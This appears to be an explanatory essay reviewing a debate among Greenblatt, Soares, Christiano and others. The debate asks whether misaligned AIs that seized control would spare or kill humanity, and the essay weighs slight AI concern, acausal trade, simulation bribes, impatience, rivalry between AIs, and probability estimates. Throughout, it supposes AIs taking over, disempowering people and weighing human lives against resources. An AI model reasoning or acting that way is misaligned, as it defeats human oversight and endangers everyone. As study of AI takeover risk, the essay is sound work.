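One reader of Redwood Research's notes objected that caring slightly about something does not mean giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would weigh people against the loss from a month's delay, on average about a quarter of a galaxy, even if it had billions of galaxies left. If a galaxy holds 100 billion stars, that is 27 billion stars, or more than three for each living person.

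Few AIs with only a slight concern for people would pass that test. Suppose an AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star. It would value eight billion lives as much as eight million stars, and it would lose that many stars in 13 minutes of delay. Another reader of Redwood Research's notes, who proposed this example, thought the AI might still slow its expansion to spare everyone.

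Greenblatt replied to the first reader that he meant a different kind of concern, which would make an AI willing to give up perhaps a billionth of its resources however many it had. He noted that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour people who already exist. The small size of the sacrifice therefore helps people most if the AI sets aside a fraction of its resources for them. If it instead weighs people against the total number of galaxies it could gain, its concern for them has to be large in absolute terms.

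### The right kind of concern

Soares expects that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem (building AI that wants what its makers intend). He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling people. But such an AI might replace people with improved imitations, which Soares counts as killing them.

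*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes for the sake of argument that an AI picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings. One of them is for free people to get what they want, and the AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. Either share would cover the resources the AI would give up by sparing Earth. But the AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

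An AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for people. Many humans who want to preserve nature would still remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly want to change them.

Several of these outcomes leave people alive, so they are better evidence that life under such an AI would go badly than that everyone would die. Shulman pressed this distinction in his exchange with Soares, arguing that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He compared predictions of certain death to climate activists' false claims that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares replied that he had discussed only the case of an indifferent AI, and that all the plausible futures he could see involve something he would call death.

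A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested a simpler motive, in which an AI respects the boundaries of creatures that already exist but has no wish to create humans. Greenblatt thinks respect for what existing agents want is a fairly natural thing for an AI to learn, though not guaranteed. This motive would avoid many of the distortions, because leaving people alone takes less interpretation than granting their wishes. The AI would still have to apply the principle to people when a galaxy is at stake.

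### Payment from outside

An AI that did not care about people might still spare them if somebody else would give it something in return. For example, it might later meet aliens who valued humans. Greenblatt also counts acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. He attributes about 60 per cent of his expectation that an AI would show slight concern for people to trade of all kinds, and 40 per cent to the AI's own preferences.

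In one version, humans who had built a safe AI, perhaps in another branch of a quantum multiverse, could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that had really defeated humanity could not be sure it wasn't in such a simulation. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a post from 2024, traces the idea to Rolf Nelson in 2007 and notes that it appears in the book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

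Suppose the AI puts the chance that it is in such a simulation at p, and the reward is a share s of the universe it hopes to win. For small p, sparing Earth at the price of a month's delay pays if

p × s > 1 / 66 billion.

If p is one in a million, the reward has to be about 265,000 galaxies. If p is one in ten, fewer than three galaxies are enough. Whether the offer works therefore depends less on how much the AI would want in return for sparing Earth than on how seriously it takes the possibility that it is being fooled.

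Soares has argued that decision theory will not save people in this way. He finds it plausible that an AI would store records of human brains and sell them to aliens, but it could do that without leaving anyone alive on Earth. A reader of Redwood Research's notes objected that some buyers might pay more for a pristine copy in storage than for people living out their lives. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that typical humans consider as bad as death. That is reasonable for buyers who care about what people want, but collectors and scientists might have other priorities.

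### When a month becomes expensive

Even an AI with some concern for people might kill them if it would lose much more than a few galaxies by waiting. This loss is easiest to calculate when it comes from impatience. If an AI values resources less by a fraction r for each year it has to wait, a short delay of d years reduces their value by a fraction of about rd. The last column of the table shows how far light travels before the value of what it reaches falls to 37 per cent, ignoring the expansion of space.

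| Yearly discount rate | Value halves in | Loss from a month's delay | Distance at which value falls to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.8 billion years | 1 in 66 billion | 5.5 billion light-years |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 58 million years | 1 in a billion | 83 million light-years |
| 0.0012% | 58,000 years | 1 in a million | 83,000 light-years |
| 1% | 69 years | 1 in 1,200 | 100 light-years |
| 12% | 5.8 years | 1 in 100 | 8 light-years |

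At the rate in the first row, the agent loses as much value to impatience as it does from losing galaxies. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt treats an AI as impatient if a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of what it values, which corresponds to a discount rate above 0.0012 per cent a year. A human with a rate of 0.0012 per cent would be extraordinarily patient, but an AI with that rate would care about little beyond the Milky Way. At 1 per cent a year, an AI willing to give up a millionth of what it valued would accept a delay of only 53 minutes.

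Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI gains less from a late victory and has more reason to accept a deal with humans now. This helps only if people can offer it something soon and it trusts them to deliver.

Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' delay barely changes the total that the AIs can collect, but it can greatly change each one's share. Suppose two equal rivals will divide everything in proportion to the size of their industries, and one stops growing for a month to protect people. If industry doubles every year, the paused AI's share falls from 50 to 48.6 per cent. If industry doubles every month, the share falls to a third, and if it doubles every week, to about 5 per cent. The AI with more industry could also launch faster probes.

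The loss disappears if both rivals pause together. An AI with slight concern for people could compensate an indifferent one for joining the pause, since they would lose so little by both waiting a month, but only if each could check that the other had kept the agreement. But cooperation between AIs does not by itself protect people. Another commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* noted that colonial powers constantly fought one another, and still expected rival AIs to cooperate in disempowering humans.

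Soares doubts there would be long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, competition gives an AI much less reason to hurry, and Christiano's leading explanation for human extinction applies to fewer cases.

Soares's second reason for expecting an AI to kill people is that they might build another superintelligence. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that survivors would build a rival that took half of everything, the AI's expected loss would be one part in two million, about 33,000 times the loss from a month's delay. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. But even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything would be an expected loss 66 times that from the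 month's delay, so the small loss from sparing Earth matters only if the AI feels extremely secure against humans.

A weaker AI would have more to fear from humans. Christiano suggests that it might carry out threats to make humans back down, or might be unable to neutralise humans without killing them. One reader of Redwood Research's notes expected an AI to release an engineered virus as soon as robots could keep its industry running. Greenblatt replied that coups tend to kill surprisingly few people, and that an early massacre could provoke a stronger response, when the AI could simply accumulate power instead. Others objected that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, which an AI would not need. That weakens the comparison, but an AI that still depended on human workers or power stations would have a strong reason to wait.

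An AI might also have a slight preference for sparing people and never act on it. Greenblatt notes that human organisations rarely do a good job of tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work, because arranging anything takes effort. He thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might do better. A reader suggested that a weak preference could be enough to settle a single choice but fail over a long plan, because the AI would have many chances to change its mind. If it had a 50% chance of continuing at each of 20 steps, it would finish about once in a million attempts. An AI that could hand the whole job to a dedicated copy of itself would avoid most of this problem.

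### Greenblatt's probabilities and his critics

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates what would happen to people if misaligned AIs took over, though he calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85 per cent, and the chance that a small motive is not enough at 20 per cent. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 times 0.8, or 68 per cent, which he rounds to 70.

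He also allows a 30 per cent chance that the AI has a much stronger motive, enough to give up more than a thousandth of its resources. This lowers the chance of failure from 20 per cent to 15 and raises the chance that people survive industrial expansion to 72 per cent. The chance of survival rises a little more because some AIs might not want to expand quickly, so he estimates a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of people. The table combines this with his other estimates, all of which assume a takeover.

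| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| Greenblatt's total | about 25% | about half of all people die on average |

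If the three chances of extinction are independent, they combine to 22 per cent, close to his total. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects 35 per cent of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points to the average death toll.

The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance of at least slight concern. One reader put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, with about 1 per cent from preferences learned in training and most of the rest from trade with aliens. Combined with Greenblatt's 20 per cent chance that a small motive fails, this leaves only an 8 to 12 per cent chance that such a motive saves people from industrial expansion. Another reader put the chance of kindness at no more than 25 per cent, and gave trade more than 1 per cent only to allow for errors in the reasoning.

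Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to 35 per cent. Under the Redwood Research notes, he also gave a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. A ten-billionth would cover a delay of six and a half months. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would provide the same incentive, if the AIs cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for another outcome. If the two motives were independent and both conditions held, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent. But he accepts that they are linked, since a world in which AIs tend to be kind would probably also contain more buyers who value people.

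Christiano estimated that a takeover has roughly a 50 per cent chance of killing billions. Yudkowsky and Soares give no number in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of their book's supplement, but they consider it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone. They say the book's title does not express complete certainty, and they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

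In 2026 a critic of Greenblatt's notes argued that outcomes in which about half of humanity dies are unlikely, because people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. The critic also argued that defences tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until they overflow, and armies protect civilians until they lose. The critic drew a comparison with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

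The critic gave a 29 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, the critic expects about 89 per cent of people to die. That matches the other figures if takeovers happen in exactly the first two groups of futures, which total 37 per cent, and half of people die on average in the second. On that reading, the estimate includes no future in which an AI takes over and then gives up the few resources needed to spare nearly everyone.

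The airliner comparison leaves out motive too, since a crashing plane cannot choose to spare its passengers. The argument about resistance is stronger, but it applies mainly before an AI has secured full control, when Greenblatt also expects many deaths. The critic's remaining argument is that today's AI systems usually defy people after slipping into a deluded or malicious persona, not after weighing what they would gain or lose. A future system might do the same and kill everyone despite great harm to itself, even if it would have to give up little to spare Earth.
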